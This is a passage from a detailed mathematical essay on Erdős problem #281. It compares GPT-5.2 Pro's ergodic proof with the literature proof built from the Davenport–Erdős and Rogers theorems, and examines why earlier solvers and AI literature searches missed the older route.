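A rough count of prime factors explains why. A typical large integer has about log log T prime factors below T. A multiple of a number m in the block has the prime factors of m, usually about log log T, and those of the other factor, usually about log log T more below T. It therefore tends to have twice the normal number, and such integers are rare. The proportion of integers that are multiples of a number in the block declines very slowly as T grows, though. *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later* (Tenenbaum, 2013) quotes an estimate whose main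 factor is 1/(log T)^0.086.

We can build a set of multiples without a density from blocks of integers, each running from T + 1 to 2T for some T. We choose the blocks so that the multiples of the first have density below 1/200, those of the second below 1/400, those of the third below 1/800, and so on. The multiples of any finite number of blocks then have density below 1/100. So far enough past each block, fewer than 1/100 of the integers up to that point are multiples of the blocks so far, and we place the next block beyond that point. Every integer in the new block is in the set, so at least 1/2 of the integers up to its end at 2T are in the set. The share falls below 1/100 again before the next block. The set therefore has lower density at most 1/100 and upper density at least 1/2.

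In this example A is at most 1/100, but the share of the integers up to N in M keeps returning to 1/2. The later moduli add almost nothing to the limit A, but each block fills a long stretch of integers when it first appears. For #281 we have to rule out an extreme version of this, in which the later moduli fill nearly all the gaps at every scale and M has density 1 even though A is less than 1.

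### The Davenport–Erdős theorem

Davenport and Erdős ruled it out in 1936. Davenport and Erdős, in *On sequences of positive integers*, proved that for every list of moduli,

- the lower density of M is A;
- the logarithmic density of M exists and is also A.

To find the logarithmic density of a set, we add up 1/n for its members n up to N, divide by the natural logarithm log N, and let N grow. The set of all positive integers has logarithmic density 1, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is close to log N.

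This weighting reduces the jumps in Besicovitch's example. The reciprocals of the integers from T + 1 to 2T add up to about log 2, or 0.69, however large T is. The reciprocals of all the integers up to 2T add up to about log(2T), so for large T the block contains half of these integers but has only a small fraction of the logarithmic weight.

The Davenport–Erdős theorem requires every residue class to be 0. With the moduli 4, 16, 64, … and the classes chosen in the first section, every integer is covered, although the finite stages never cover more than a third. *Sarnak's Program for Erdős Sieves. Part I* (2026) constructs classes for which the uncovered set doesn't have a logarithmic density. In that example, the set formed by taking the smallest member of each class in absolute value has no logarithmic density either. The Davenport–Erdős theorem therefore doesn't extend to arbitrary classes,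 and the literature proof needs Rogers' theorem to handle them.

Half of the proof is trivial. M contains Mₖ, so its lower density is at least Aₖ for every k, and therefore at least A. For the other half, it is enough to show that the upper logarithmic density of M is at most A. For any set of positive integers, as Stakėnas (2010), in *On the densities of rational multiples*, recalls,

lower density ≤ lower logarithmic density ≤ upper logarithmic density ≤ upper density.

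If the lower density of M is at least A and its upper logarithmic density is at most A, the first three of these quantities all equal A.

The 1936 paper proves its result by studying the sum of 1/nˢ over the members of M as s decreases to 1, and applying a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood that turns information about such sums into information about averages. In a second paper called *On Sequences of Positive Integers*, published in 1951, Davenport and Erdős gave a direct proof that sorts the moduli by prime factors instead of size.

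Fix a number r, and let Sᵣ be the set of integers divisible by at least one modulus whose prime factors are all among the first r primes. There may be infinitely many such moduli, but their reciprocals have a finite sum, because the reciprocals of all positive integers with only those prime factors add up to 1/Pᵣ, where Pᵣ = (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)…(1 − 1/pᵣ). By the easy case above, Sᵣ has a natural density, which we call Bᵣ.

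As r grows, Bᵣ tends to A without exceeding it. Once the first r primes include all the prime factors of n₁, …, nₖ, the set Sᵣ contains Mₖ, so Bᵣ ≥ Aₖ. Also, Bᵣ ≤ A because Bᵣ is the limit of the densities that we get from finitely many of the moduli at a time, and none of these exceeds A.

Among the members of M up to some large x, those in Sᵣ contribute Bᵣ to the logarithmic density, because a set with a natural density has the same logarithmic density. It remains to bound the contribution of the others. Each of these is divisible by at least one modulus, and every modulus that divides it has a prime factor beyond the first r.

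Let h be the number of primes up to x. Every integer up to x is built from the first h primes. We can therefore only overestimate if we sum 1/m over all the integers m, of any size, that are built from the first h primes and lie in M but not in Sᵣ. This larger sum has an exact value:

Σ 1/m = (Bₕ − Bᵣ)/Pₕ.

For each integer m built from the first h primes, the integers that equal m times a number with none of these primes as a factor have density Pₕ/m. Every positive integer has exactly one such m, and multiplying m by a number without these prime factors doesn't affect whether it is in Sₕ or Sᵣ. The densities for the m in M therefore add up to Bₕ, and those for the m in Sᵣ add up to Bᵣ. Subtracting and dividing by Pₕ gives the formula.

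By Mertens' theorem, 1/Pₕ is about 1.78 log x, so it is at most C log x for some constant C. When we divide the sum by log x, the remaining members of M contribute at most C(Bₕ − Bᵣ), which is at most C(A − Bᵣ). The upper logarithmic density of M is therefore at most

Bᵣ + C(A − Bᵣ).

This is true for every r. As r grows, Bᵣ tends to A and the bound tends to A, which completes the proof.

The weights 1/n are essential because, although the larger sum includes integers far beyond x, their reciprocals add up to a finite amount of the right size. Davenport and Erdős point out that a density with the weights 1/nˢ for some s < 1, which count large integers more heavily, need not exist, again because of Besicovitch's example.

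### The complete proof

Suppose that a list of moduli satisfies the hypothesis of #281, and let ε > 0. Choose class 0 for every modulus. By the hypothesis, the integers left uncovered have density 0, so M has density 1. Its lower density is then also 1, and the Davenport–Erdős theorem gives A = 1. The densities Aₖ therefore tend to 1, and we can pick a k with Aₖ > 1 − ε. By Rogers' theorem, every choice a satisfies

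d(Uₖ(a)) ≤ d(Uₖ(0)) = 1 − Aₖ < ε.

This is the conclusion that Erdős and Graham asked for.

Class 0 is the worst choice at every stage, so any k that works for it works for every other choice. Since class 0 is also one of the choices, for a given ε the smallest k that works for all of them is the first one with Aₖ > 1 − ε.

For example, let the moduli be 2, 3, 4, 5, …. If we choose class 0 for every modulus, the composite moduli remove nothing new, so the uncovered density depends only on the primes. It first falls below 0.1 at the prime 257, which is the 256th modulus. By Rogers' theorem, k = 256 therefore works for ε = 0.1, whichever classes we choose.

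The proof also gives more than the problem asked. It uses the hypothesis only for the choice where every class is 0, so any list whose multiples have density 1, called a Behrend sequence, satisfies the conclusion and therefore the hypothesis for every other choice of classes. The condition in #281, though stated for infinitely many choices of classes, is thus equivalent to the list being a Behrend sequence.

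### KoishiChan's version

KoishiChan's original argument used logarithmic density and combined Rogers' theorem with Theorem 12 of *Sequences*, the 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth that also contains Rogers' theorem. In the form of Theorem 12 that Stakėnas derives from their argument, the logarithmic density of M exists and is the limit of the logarithmic densities of the sets Mₖ.

For class 0, the hypothesis of #281 implies that the uncovered set has natural density 0. By the chain of inequalities above, its logarithmic density is also 0, so M has logarithmic density 1. The logarithmic densities of the sets Mₖ then tend to 1. Each Mₖ is periodic, so its logarithmic density equals its natural density Aₖ. Hence Aₖ tends to 1, and Rogers' theorem extends the bound to all other choices as before.

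The 1936 paper, to which Tao traced the result, also states that the lower density of M is A, so the proof does not need to go through logarithmic density. KoishiChan's version would work even if we knew only that the integers left uncovered by class 0 have logarithmic density 0. This is no weaker than knowing that they have natural density 0, because the 1936 theorem then gives M lower density 1.

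## Was the problem already solved before 2026, and why did nobody notice?

Both theorems behind the literature proof were in print by 1966, and together they answer #281 in a few lines. But nobody is known to have combined them for this purpose before KoishiChan did so in January 2026.

### What was in print

Davenport and Erdős published their theorem in 1936, and Rogers' theorem appeared in 1966 in Halberstam and Roth's *Sequences*. That book also contains Theorem 12, the result on multiples that KoishiChan used. A reader of *Sequences* therefore had everything needed to answer #281 fourteen years before Erdős and Graham asked it.

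The 1936 paper doesn't contain the solution, although some online commenters wrote that Erdős himself had published it 90 years ago. Its theorem is about multiples, so it covers only the choice of class 0 for every modulus, and extending the result to all other choices takes Rogers' theorem. KoishiChan posted the literature proof after Somani's announcement, so as a written argument it is slightly newer than GPT-5.2 Pro's. The term "earlier proof" therefore overstates what existed, as does The Decoder's plural, "earlier proofs".

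Erdős had settled problem #333 himself, so someone only had to find the paper, whereas #281 required someone to find two theorems and notice that they could be combined. Tao's wiki lists #281 among results with an earlier solution in the literature. That is reasonable, though "solution" is a generous term because nobody had connected the two theorems.

If an older text states the result, it is probably in work on sets of multiples or covering congruences. Work on sets of multiples deals with infinite lists of moduli but only needs class 0. Work on covering congruences allows any classes, but its central questions are about finite lists. Problem #281 combines an infinite list with arbitrary classes, so it falls between the two. As of 14 January 2026, the entry for #281 on Bloom's website recorded only easy facts, such as the infinite sum of reciprocals, and mentioned no later work. An older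 statement may still turn up in a little-read paper.

### The record of Rogers' theorem

Rogers did not publish the theorem himself. Halberstam and Roth give it on pages 242 to 244 of their book and describe it in a footnote as "unpublished; communicated to the authors by Professor Rogers". According to Tao, they use it mainly to simplify the proof of another theorem of Erdős. Tao could find only three later works that cite it: a 1996 paper by Lewis, the 2007 paper by Filaseta, Ford and three others, and a 2008 paper by Ford that mentions it briefly.

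An equivalent form of Rogers' theorem also appears as Lemma 2.3 in R. J. Simpson's 1986 paper on exact coverings, which are systems of congruence classes that contain every integer exactly once. Kucheriaviy notes that Simpson proved it independently. Anyone who looked only for citations of Rogers could easily miss Simpson's version.

Of the works that cite Rogers, the 2007 paper has the clearest connection to #281. In it, Filaseta and colleagues proved strong forms of three conjectures about covering the integers with large moduli. All three appear in some form in Erdős and Graham's 1980 survey, the source of #281. One is that, for any fixed K > 1 and large enough N, choosing one residue class for each integer modulus between N and KN always leaves at least some fixed positive density of the integers uncovered. Erdős had written that he was not at all sure such a bound was possible, and offered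 $100 for an answer. Filaseta and colleagues proved that any bound below 1/K works.

These conjectures concern how little a well-chosen set of classes can leave uncovered, whereas #281 depends on the choice that leaves the most. Rogers' theorem describes that choice, but the paper uses it only for a comparison in the introduction, where it cites a page of Halberstam and Roth but gives no proof. Tenenbaum is thanked in the acknowledgements for pointing out the theorem.

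So by 2005, when the preprint appeared, Tenenbaum and the five authors knew Rogers' theorem. The five were working on conjectures from the same survey as #281, and Tenenbaum was an expert on sets of multiples and had written about them with Erdős. There is no sign that any of them considered #281 at the time.

### The answer three entries away

Problem #278 on Bloom's website is to find the largest density that a choice of classes can cover for a given finite list of moduli, and to determine whether choosing the same remainder for every modulus gives the smallest density.

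The second question is a restatement of Rogers' theorem. If every chosen remainder is a, the classes are the multiples of the moduli shifted by a. A shift doesn't change density, so using the same remainder for every modulus covers the same density of integers as using 0.

Cambie's *Proving it is impossible; on Erdős problem #278* (2025) traces the problem to page 28 of the 1980 survey. Erdős and Graham thus posed as an open question a statement that Halberstam and Roth had printed as a theorem in 1966. This is strong evidence that Erdős and Graham didn't have Rogers' theorem in mind when they wrote the survey.

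The answer was on the website before Somani's query. *Problem #278*, a copy of the entry last checked on 14 January 2026, credits Simpson with settling the second question. It gives a formula for the smallest density that the classes can cover, which is the number Aₖ from the previous section. Anyone who applied this result to #281 would only have had to show that Aₖ tends to 1 if the multiples of all the moduli have density 1, and the 1936 theorem proves this.

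Cambie's note, dated 26 August 2025, also states that equal remainders are the worst choice and cites Simpson's lemma. This takes up only one sentence because the note is about the best choice. For the moduli 3, 6 and 15, equal remainders leave 2/3 of the integers uncovered, since multiples of 6 and 15 are already multiples of 3. A better choice is to keep 0 (mod 3) and place the other two classes among the integers with remainder 1 or 2 modulo 3. If both have remainder 1, they overlap, and 7/15 of the integers stay uncovered. If one has remainder 1 and the other has remainder 2, the uncovered density falls to 13/30.

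With more moduli of the form 3p, where p is a prime, the best choice depends on how we divide the primes into two groups. Cambie shows that finding the best division is a knapsack problem, a kind of packing problem that can be very hard, and argues that no general formula exists. Solving #281 requires only the worst choice, which is always the same.

### Was the theorem available online?

Tao wrote in his blog post that, as far as he could tell, Rogers' result was not available online. He thought this could explain why mathematicians rarely cite it and why AI tools didn't find it.

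This is wrong about the statement of the theorem. Filaseta and colleagues had stated it in a freely available preprint in July 2005, crediting it to Rogers. Cambie's note and the entry for #278 also contained it, or an equivalent fact, credited to Simpson. But Tao cites the 2007 paper in his post, so he probably meant a full account with a proof, which none of these three texts has.

| Text | Credits | Gives a proof? |
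|---|---|---|
| Halberstam and Roth, 1966 | Rogers | Yes |
| Simpson, 1986 | Own lemma | Yes |
| Filaseta and colleagues, 2005 preprint and 2007 article | Rogers | No |
| Cambie, 2025 | Simpson | No |
| *Problem #278*, January 2026 | Simpson | No |

The split between the two names may have been a bigger obstacle than the missing proof. Solving #281 only requires knowing that the theorem is true and where to find a proof, and each of the last three texts cites a published source. But Filaseta and colleagues don't cite Simpson, and Cambie doesn't cite Halberstam and Roth. A reader who started from the website would have reached Simpson's paper on exact coverings, and might never have opened the book that contains both halves of the literature proof.

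### Why did Erdős miss it?

Bloom and Tao were surprised that Erdős had overlooked the argument, since he co-wrote the 1936 paper. When Tao wrote to Tenenbaum about it, Tenenbaum speculated that the problem's formulation had "been altered in some way". Perhaps Erdős had a harder question in mind, and the printed version was a mistake.

This is possible, because a small change to the quantifiers in #281 can change the answer. If the hypothesis required only one choice of classes to leave density 0 uncovered, the answer would be no. With the moduli 2, 4, 8, …, the classes 1 (mod 2), 2 (mod 4), 4 (mod 8) and so on leave only the integer 0 uncovered, but choosing class 0 every time leaves half of the integers uncovered, however many moduli are used. That version is also easy, though, so it doesn't explain why Erdős would have thought the question worth asking. Problem #278 also makes the suggestion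 less necessary. If Erdős and Graham didn't know in 1980 that class 0 is the worst choice, #281 would have looked open to them as stated.

Tao's explanation was that Rogers' theorem "simply has not had the dissemination it deserves". He pointed out that the 2007 paper's authors, all leading experts, had not known it until Tenenbaum told them. He found it "perhaps not inconceivable" that even Erdős had failed to recall it when he and Graham compiled their long list of questions. Tao put this cautiously, but the second question of #278 supports him more directly than the number of citations does. Erdős knew the book, which he later recommended to readers as "excellent", but he could easily have forgotten a lemma on page 242, especially one used there mainly to prove something else.

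This explanation works well for 1980 but less well for the years after 2005. By then, several experts knew the theorem, and from 2023 Bloom's site listed #278 and #281 close together. Somebody at the site also knew Simpson's result, since the entry for #278 included it. But it seems nobody had looked hard at #281. According to Tao's wiki, a problem that appears only once in the literature, with little follow-up, may well be one of the easier ones. The site's entry for #281 fits that description. After GPT-5.2 Pro's proof drew people to the forum thread, someone found the older route within about a day.

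### The theory of the wrong tools

Before KoishiChan's comment, Tao had offered a different explanation on the forum. The ergodic proof relies on Birkhoff's theorem, and Tao's version uses the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality instead. Erdős and Graham surely knew these tools, he wrote, but would not instinctively have used them on such a problem. The theory of covering congruences, which they knew very well, looked relevant but turned out not to be. They might therefore have thought the problem was harder than it was.

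Tao judged #281 to be "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", who would still have to work out how to transfer the problem to an ergodic setting. But the people who had looked at it were mainly experts in probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences, which on this view is why it stayed open.

The literature proof weakens the explanation that specialists were unsuited to the problem more than it weakens any of the others. It combines a theorem about congruence classes with a theorem that Erdős helped to prove, and neither uses ergodic theory. The specialists had the right background for a shorter proof and lacked only one elementary lemma.

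Part of Tao's idea still holds in a weaker form. Specialists in covering congruences mostly want to cover as much as possible, as the 2007 paper shows, so they had little reason to study the choice of classes that covers the least, even though their tools were suitable.

### Why the AI searches found nothing

Literature searches with AI tools also failed to find an earlier solution, and GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was announced with the statement "no prior solutions found". That is still literally true, since no known text from before 2026 contains a solution. But the searches failed as a test of whether the result was new to mathematics, because they missed that it follows immediately from known theorems.

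The statement of Rogers' theorem had been online since 2005, so Tao's explanation that the tools didn't know the theorem because it wasn't online can't be the whole story. A more likely reason is that searching for a solution to #281 means looking for texts that discuss the same question, and there were hardly any. The useful texts don't mention #281 and describe their results in other terms. Simpson's lemma is in a paper about exact coverings, the entry for #278 is about finite lists, and the 1936 paper is about sequences of integers and their multiples.

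KoishiChan instead recognised that Rogers' theorem turns #281 into a question about multiples, a subject with its own large literature.

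## How different are the two proofs?

The two proofs follow the same broad plan but carry it out with different mathematics. Only the literature proof shows how to find k, and it uses the hypothesis for just one choice of classes. The ergodic proof doesn't use prime factorisation, so it also works for grids of points in the plane, where Rogers' theorem is false.

### What Tao wrote

When Tao announced in a forum comment that #281 was moving to the wiki's section for results with an earlier solution, he added in parentheses that "the new proof is still rather different from the literature proof". Without that remark, readers could have taken the move to mean that GPT-5.2 Pro had reproduced an old argument.

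Tao was comparing the new proof with one other proof, which KoishiChan had only just put together. He regarded the new proof's method as a variant of Furstenberg's correspondence principle, a standard tool, and did not write that the method was new to mathematics. In The Decoder's report, his remark comes right after a clause about earlier proofs that may have influenced the model, so it looks like a reply to that concern. But Tao made no claim about where the model got its argument.

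Okonkwo reports that Tao also called them "different proofs" despite some conceptual overlap, but doesn't explain the overlap. Neither remark lists the differences, but we can work them out from the proofs.

| | Literature proof | Ergodic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Key idea | Class 0 is the worst choice at every stage, so it is enough to study multiples | If the finite stages of some choice don't shrink to 0, a shifted choice violates the hypothesis |
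| Tools | Rogers' theorem and the Davenport–Erdős theorem | Haar measure, Birkhoff's theorem or Fatou's lemma, compactness |
| Use of the hypothesis | Only for class 0 | For shifts of every choice |
| Information about k | The smallest k is the first at which class 0 leaves less than ε | Some k exists |
| Reach | A stronger theorem for the integers, but no proof for the plane | Also works for the plane |

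The tools differ most in how they treat primes. The proof of Rogers' theorem moves the classes to 0 one prime at a time, and Davenport and Erdős's 1951 argument sorts the moduli by their prime factors. The ergodic proof never factorises a modulus. It needs only finitely many classes for each modulus and a measure that shifting leaves unchanged.

### One choice or all of them

The ergodic proof cannot start from the hypothesis for class 0 alone. Suppose that V(0), the set of profinite integers that class 0 leaves uncovered, has positive measure δ. By Birkhoff's theorem, the choice −x then leaves density δ uncovered for almost every profinite integer x. To contradict this, we need the hypothesis for at least one of these x. If we know it only for x = 0, we get no contradiction, because 0 could be in the measure-0 set of exceptions that Birkhoff's theorem allows.

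Such exceptions do occur, as the original classes for the powers of 4 showed by covering every integer.

The Davenport–Erdős theorem shows that this can't happen with class 0, because the integers that class 0 leaves uncovered have upper density 1 − A, which is also the Haar measure of V(0). The starting point 0 can still be unusual in a milder way. In Besicovitch's example, the uncovered share of the integers from 1 to N has no limit as N grows, but if we count from almost any other profinite starting point, the share converges to a limit of at least 99/100.

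### Finding k

With the literature proof, we only have to choose class 0 for each modulus and add moduli until the uncovered density is below ε. The ergodic proof doesn't single out a choice to check, but it guarantees that a cruder search over all choices will end. For each k, there are finitely many ways to choose the first k classes, so we can calculate the uncovered density for all of them and stop when the largest is below ε.

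The two searches find the same k, but the second involves far more work. For the moduli 2, 3, 4, … and ε = 0.1, both end at k = 256. At that point, Rogers' theorem reduces the number of choices to check from 2 × 3 × 4 × … × 257, which has 510 digits, to one.

No proof could give a k that depends on ε alone. For example, let the moduli be the primes from 1009 onwards. They satisfy the hypothesis, but the first 100 cover at most 100/1009 of the integers, which is less than a tenth. We can make the required k as large as we like by starting the list at a larger prime.

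### Where Rogers' theorem fails

After reading Tao's blog post, Kucheriaviy investigated where else Rogers' theorem holds. The simplest example where it fails is a plane over a finite field. A finite field is a number system with only q elements in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. When q is prime, the remainders modulo q form one. The plane consists of the q² pairs of elements, and each line through the origin contains q points.

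Three different lines through the origin have only the origin in common, so together they cover 3q − 2 points. If one of them is shifted off the origin, it meets each of the other two in one point, and those two still meet at the origin. Three points now lie on two lines each, so the lines cover 3q − 3 points. By Rogers' theorem, such a shift could never lower the number of covered points if the lines were classes of integers.

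The proof of Rogers' theorem fails for the lines because none of them contains another, whereas the multiples of p, p² and p³ are nested. The theorem itself also fails in every finite abelian group that isn't cyclic, because such a group has a plane over the field of p elements as a quotient for some prime p. Tao's form of Rogers' theorem covers cyclic groups, so a finite abelian group satisfies the theorem for all collections of subgroups exactly when it is cyclic.

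Kucheriaviy's main result is about orders, which are rings of algebraic integers such as Z[i] (the numbers a + bi with integers a and b) or the smaller ring Z[2i] (the numbers a + 2bi). In an order, the sets of multiples of a modulus are replaced by ideals, which are subgroups that contain all products of their members with elements of the ring. Kucheriaviy proves that an order satisfies the analogue of Rogers' theorem for all finite collections of nonzero ideals if and only if it is a Dedekind domain, meaning that every nonzero ideal factorises uniquely into prime ideals. If the order is not a Dedekind domain, the analogue fails for some collection of three ideals.

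Z[i] is a Dedekind domain, but Z[2i] isn't. Kucheriaviy's counterexample in Z[2i] uses the ideals (2), (2i) and (2 + 2i, 4), where the brackets list the numbers that generate each ideal. We can work out what these are by writing their members as 2u + 2vi, with integers u and v:

- (2) consists of the numbers with v even;
- (2i) consists of those with u even;
- (2 + 2i, 4) consists of those with u + v even.

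This is the example of the three lines with q = 2. Together the ideals contain every number 2u + 2vi, which is half of Z[2i]. Adding 2 to every member of (2i) gives the set with u odd, so the numbers with u even and v odd are no longer covered, and the covered share drops from 1/2 to 3/8. The example doesn't work in Z[i] because multiplying by i turns each of the first two sets into the other, so neither is an ideal there.

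### The same problem in the plane

Kucheriaviy doesn't discuss the ergodic proof, but his example suggests a way to test it. The test replaces the moduli with an infinite list of sublattices of Z², the set of points (x, y) with integer coordinates. A sublattice here is a subgroup of Z² such that finitely many shifted copies of it fill Z². One example is the set of points with x even. Current research on coverings by sublattices includes Cremona and Koymans (2026), *Lattice coverings and homogeneous covering congruences*, and *On covering systems over finite nilpotent groups and lattices* (2026).

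We choose one shifted copy of each sublattice, and measure a set's density by its share of the points in an N × N square as N grows. We assume that every such choice leaves a set of density 0 uncovered. As in #281, we ask whether for every ε > 0 there is a k such that, for every choice, the first k copies leave a set of density less than ε uncovered.

In Z², it isn't enough to know what happens when every sublattice is unshifted (class 0). For example, the list could start with the points where x is even, those where y is even and those where x + y is even. These three sublattices cover Z². But if we replace the third with its shifted copy, the points where x + y is odd, then the points with both coordinates odd, a quarter of Z², stay uncovered. The list could continue with the points where x is a multiple of 4, of 16, of 64 and so on, all unshifted. These cover nothing new, because x is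 even at each of them, so a quarter of Z² stays uncovered at every later stage.

The ergodic proof, however, carries over if we replace the profinite integers with pairs of them, which also have a Haar measure. Each sublattice contains all points whose coordinates are both multiples of some number M, so the points that the first k copies leave uncovered form a repeating pattern. Their density therefore equals the measure of the corresponding set of pairs. As before, the measure of V(a) is the limit of these densities as k grows.

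Shifting by a pair x gives another choice of copies of the same sublattices, so the hypothesis applies to it. The averaging argument, with N × N squares in place of runs of N integers, then shows that V(a) has measure 0 for every choice a. Each sublattice has only finitely many shifted copies, so the compactness argument still gives one k for all choices.

GPT-5.2 Pro's version used Birkhoff's theorem for the single transformation x → x + 1. The plane has two directions, so this version would need a two-dimensional form of the theorem there. Averaging avoids this and works in any number of dimensions. It therefore also applies to the nonzero ideals of every order, since an order under addition has the same structure as the integer points in some number of dimensions. In Z[2i], the ergodic proof works even though Rogers' theorem fails there.

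An example shows how different the two settings are. The list starts with the three sublattices above, continues with the points where x is divisible by 3, by 5, by 7 and so on through the odd primes, and satisfies the hypothesis. Whichever copies we choose, the first three leave either nothing or a quarter of Z² uncovered, and each prime p then removes 1/p of what is left. For ε = 0.05, the correct answer is k = 57, because some choices leave a quarter uncovered after the first three and, by the table in the first section, it takes the odd primes up to 257 to bring this below 0.05. Looking only at the unshifted choice would suggest k = 3.

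### The case that the proofs are close

Both proofs must show that, for an individual choice of congruence classes, the density left uncovered after k moduli shrinks to 0 as k grows, and then control all choices at once. The literature proof uses the Davenport–Erdős theorem for the first task and Rogers' theorem for the second. The ergodic proof uses shifts for the first and compactness for the second.

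We can combine parts of the two proofs. If we apply the shift argument only to class 0, it shows that V(0) has measure 0, so the density that class 0 leaves uncovered after k moduli tends to 0. Rogers' theorem then extends this to every choice. This mixed proof needs neither the Davenport–Erdős theorem nor compactness, and it gives the same k as the literature proof. The opposite combination, the Davenport–Erdős theorem with compactness, doesn't work because the theorem handles only class 0 and the compactness argument needs the densities to tend to 0 for every choice.

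The shared plan is weak evidence of closeness, because almost any proof of #281 would have to do both things.

A better argument is that the first halves of the two proofs study the same averages. The Davenport–Erdős theorem and Birkhoff's theorem both relate the measure of V(0) to the uncovered share of a long run of integers. Davenport and Erdős start the run at 0, while Birkhoff's theorem applies to almost every starting point.

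Mathematicians were already using these ideas together in work on B-free integers, the integers that aren't divisible by any member of a given set B. *B-free sets and dynamics* (2015) studies them through the Mirsky measure, which describes how often each pattern of B-free and other integers should occur. *Basic thermodynamical formalism for sandwich subshifts* (2024) explains that this measure comes from Haar measure on a compact group whose elements are consistent choices of remainders for the members of B. The group is a version of the profinite integers that keeps only the moduli in B. *Dynamics of B-free systems generated by Behrend sets. I* (2022) notes that, by the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the pattern of B-free integers follows the Mirsky measure along a suitable sequence of lengths N. One proof in *Dynamics of B-free sets* (2017) uses both Haar measure and the fact that, for a Behrend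 sequence, the density left uncovered at the finite stages tends to 0.

A specialist in B-free integers might see the first halves of the two proofs as closely related. But B-free integers are those that avoid residue class 0 modulo every member of B, so the overlap doesn't extend to the second half of #281, where a proof has to handle all other choices of residue classes.

### What makes two proofs different?

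There is no agreed test for when two proofs are the same, but vocabulary is a poor guide. Tao's version of the ergodic proof doesn't mention Haar measure or profinite integers, but it is a translation of GPT-5.2 Pro's argument, and few mathematicians would call it a separate proof. One theme of Tao's 2006 lectures on Szemerédi's theorem was the strong similarity of ideas between ergodic and combinatorial approaches that "initially seem rather different". He later used the phrase "rather different" about #281 too. So the two proofs of #281 aren't different just because only one of them uses ergodic theory.

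Comparing the theorems that each proof cites is also unreliable. Replacing Birkhoff's theorem with Fatou's lemma changes the list but hardly changes the argument. Tao pointed out that Rogers' theorem can also be proved by the method of compressions. Using that proof wouldn't give a new solution to #281, because the rest of the argument uses only the statement of Rogers' theorem.

A more useful test is to change the assumptions or the setting and see whether each proof still works. If one were a step-by-step translation of the other, any change that breaks one should break the other, but that isn't the case here. For the integers, the literature proof needs the hypothesis only for class 0, which isn't enough for the ergodic proof. In the plane, the ergodic proof works but the literature proof can't, because it would show that the unshifted choice is enough, which is false in the example with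 a quarter of Z² left over.

By this test, Tao's translation belongs with GPT-5.2 Pro's proof. It needs the hypothesis for choices other than class 0, and it should extend to the plane with a two-dimensional maximal inequality. The mixed proof falls between the two originals. Like the literature proof, it finds k from class 0 and fails in the plane, but like the ergodic proof, it needs the hypothesis for shifted choices.

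Tao's "rather different" therefore seems right, though it fits the second halves of the proofs better than the first. The earlier proof uses Rogers' theorem to compare the choices and identify the worst, while GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses compactness to get a single k without comparing them.

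## Could the model have taken its proof from training data?

GPT-5.2 Pro almost certainly learned the theorems in its proof from training data, since they are in standard textbooks. It can't have copied KoishiChan's proof, which uses the two older theorems, because that proof appeared on the forum only afterwards. It may have adapted an older argument about a similar statement. Nobody has identified such an argument, but outsiders can't rule out this possibility.

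### Where the claim about influence comes from

The Decoder suggested that earlier proofs "may have influenced the model's answer" and, in the same sentence, reported that Tao "confirms" the new proof is "rather different". Only the words "rather different" are Tao's. "Confirms" makes it look as though someone had asked him whether earlier proofs influenced the model.

Tao didn't say in his forum comment whether earlier work influenced the model's proof. If anything, his blog post is evidence against such influence, because he thought AI tools didn't know Rogers' theorem.

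The Decoder then turned to Tao's warning that people hear about AI successes far more often than failures. Tao (2026) posted it on Mastodon at 18:41 UTC on 17 January, more than six hours before Somani announced the proof, so he wasn't commenting on #281. His post also doesn't mention earlier proofs influencing a model, so The Decoder seems to have added the clause about influence itself. The writer may have inferred the influence from #281's move to the wiki's section for results with an earlier solution, but the existence of an earlier solution doesn't show that the model had learned it.

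Tao's post gives an indirect reason to take this possibility seriously. He put the true success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", mostly on the easier ones. With a little over 600 problems open, that is roughly 6 to 12 successes. A problem is more likely to be among them if its solution is close to something in the training data. Before examining the proof of #281, we should therefore expect some influence from the training data and try to determine what kind.

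### Four kinds of influence

A model can reproduce a whole proof, adapt a proof of a similar result, apply theorems it has learned, or use general techniques, and each possibility requires different evidence.

| Kind of influence | What would show it | What we know about #281 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a proof of #281 | An older text with the same proof | No such text has turned up |
| Adapting a proof of a similar statement | An older argument with the same unusual steps | Possible, but nobody has named a source |
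| Applying known theorems | The theorems are in texts that any large training set would include | Almost certain |
| Using general techniques | The techniques are common in textbooks and in other models' answers | Almost certain |

Given the dates, the model could not have reproduced KoishiChan's proof, but it could have learned the two older theorems and combined them itself. In that case we would expect its proof to use them, but it uses neither.

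An unknown ergodic proof in the training data is harder to rule out. Tao thought a competent specialist could have found one, so somebody may have proved the statement as a lemma without connecting it to Erdős's problem. Given the same prompt, DeepSeek failed, producing the compactness step but nothing like the shift argument. This is weak evidence that no such proof was widely available. However, AI companies train on different data, and one model may retain a rare text that was missing from another's training data.

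GPT-5.2 Pro could realistically have adapted an existing argument, because it seems to have done so for other Erdős problems. Kevin Barreto helped to obtain the model's solutions to #205, #401, #728 and #729. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), which he co-authored with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, reports his view that all four solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. The one for #205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on that problem's thread. The other three appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likewise describes #728 as a minor open problem that was solved with known methods.

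Nobody has named a comparable source for #281. The most closely related papers mentioned so far are those on B-free integers, but the model would still have had to extend their methods from residue class 0 to arbitrary residue classes. The shift argument is common in ergodic theory and probably appears in many papers about other questions, any of which the model could have used as a template.

We could check whether GPT-5.2 Pro adapted an existing proof or combined standard steps itself by looking for unusual choices that its proof shares with older ones. For example, it used Birkhoff's theorem where a simple average is enough. If an older paper also used the theorem there, with the steps in the same order and similar notation, that would suggest the model drew on it. The shared use of the theorem alone would be weak evidence, because Birkhoff's theorem is an obvious choice for this step.

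The training data surely included the theorems used in the proof. Dini's theorem is in undergraduate analysis textbooks, and Haar measure and Birkhoff's theorem are in graduate ones. The compactness argument is just as common, which is consistent with DeepSeek also finding it.

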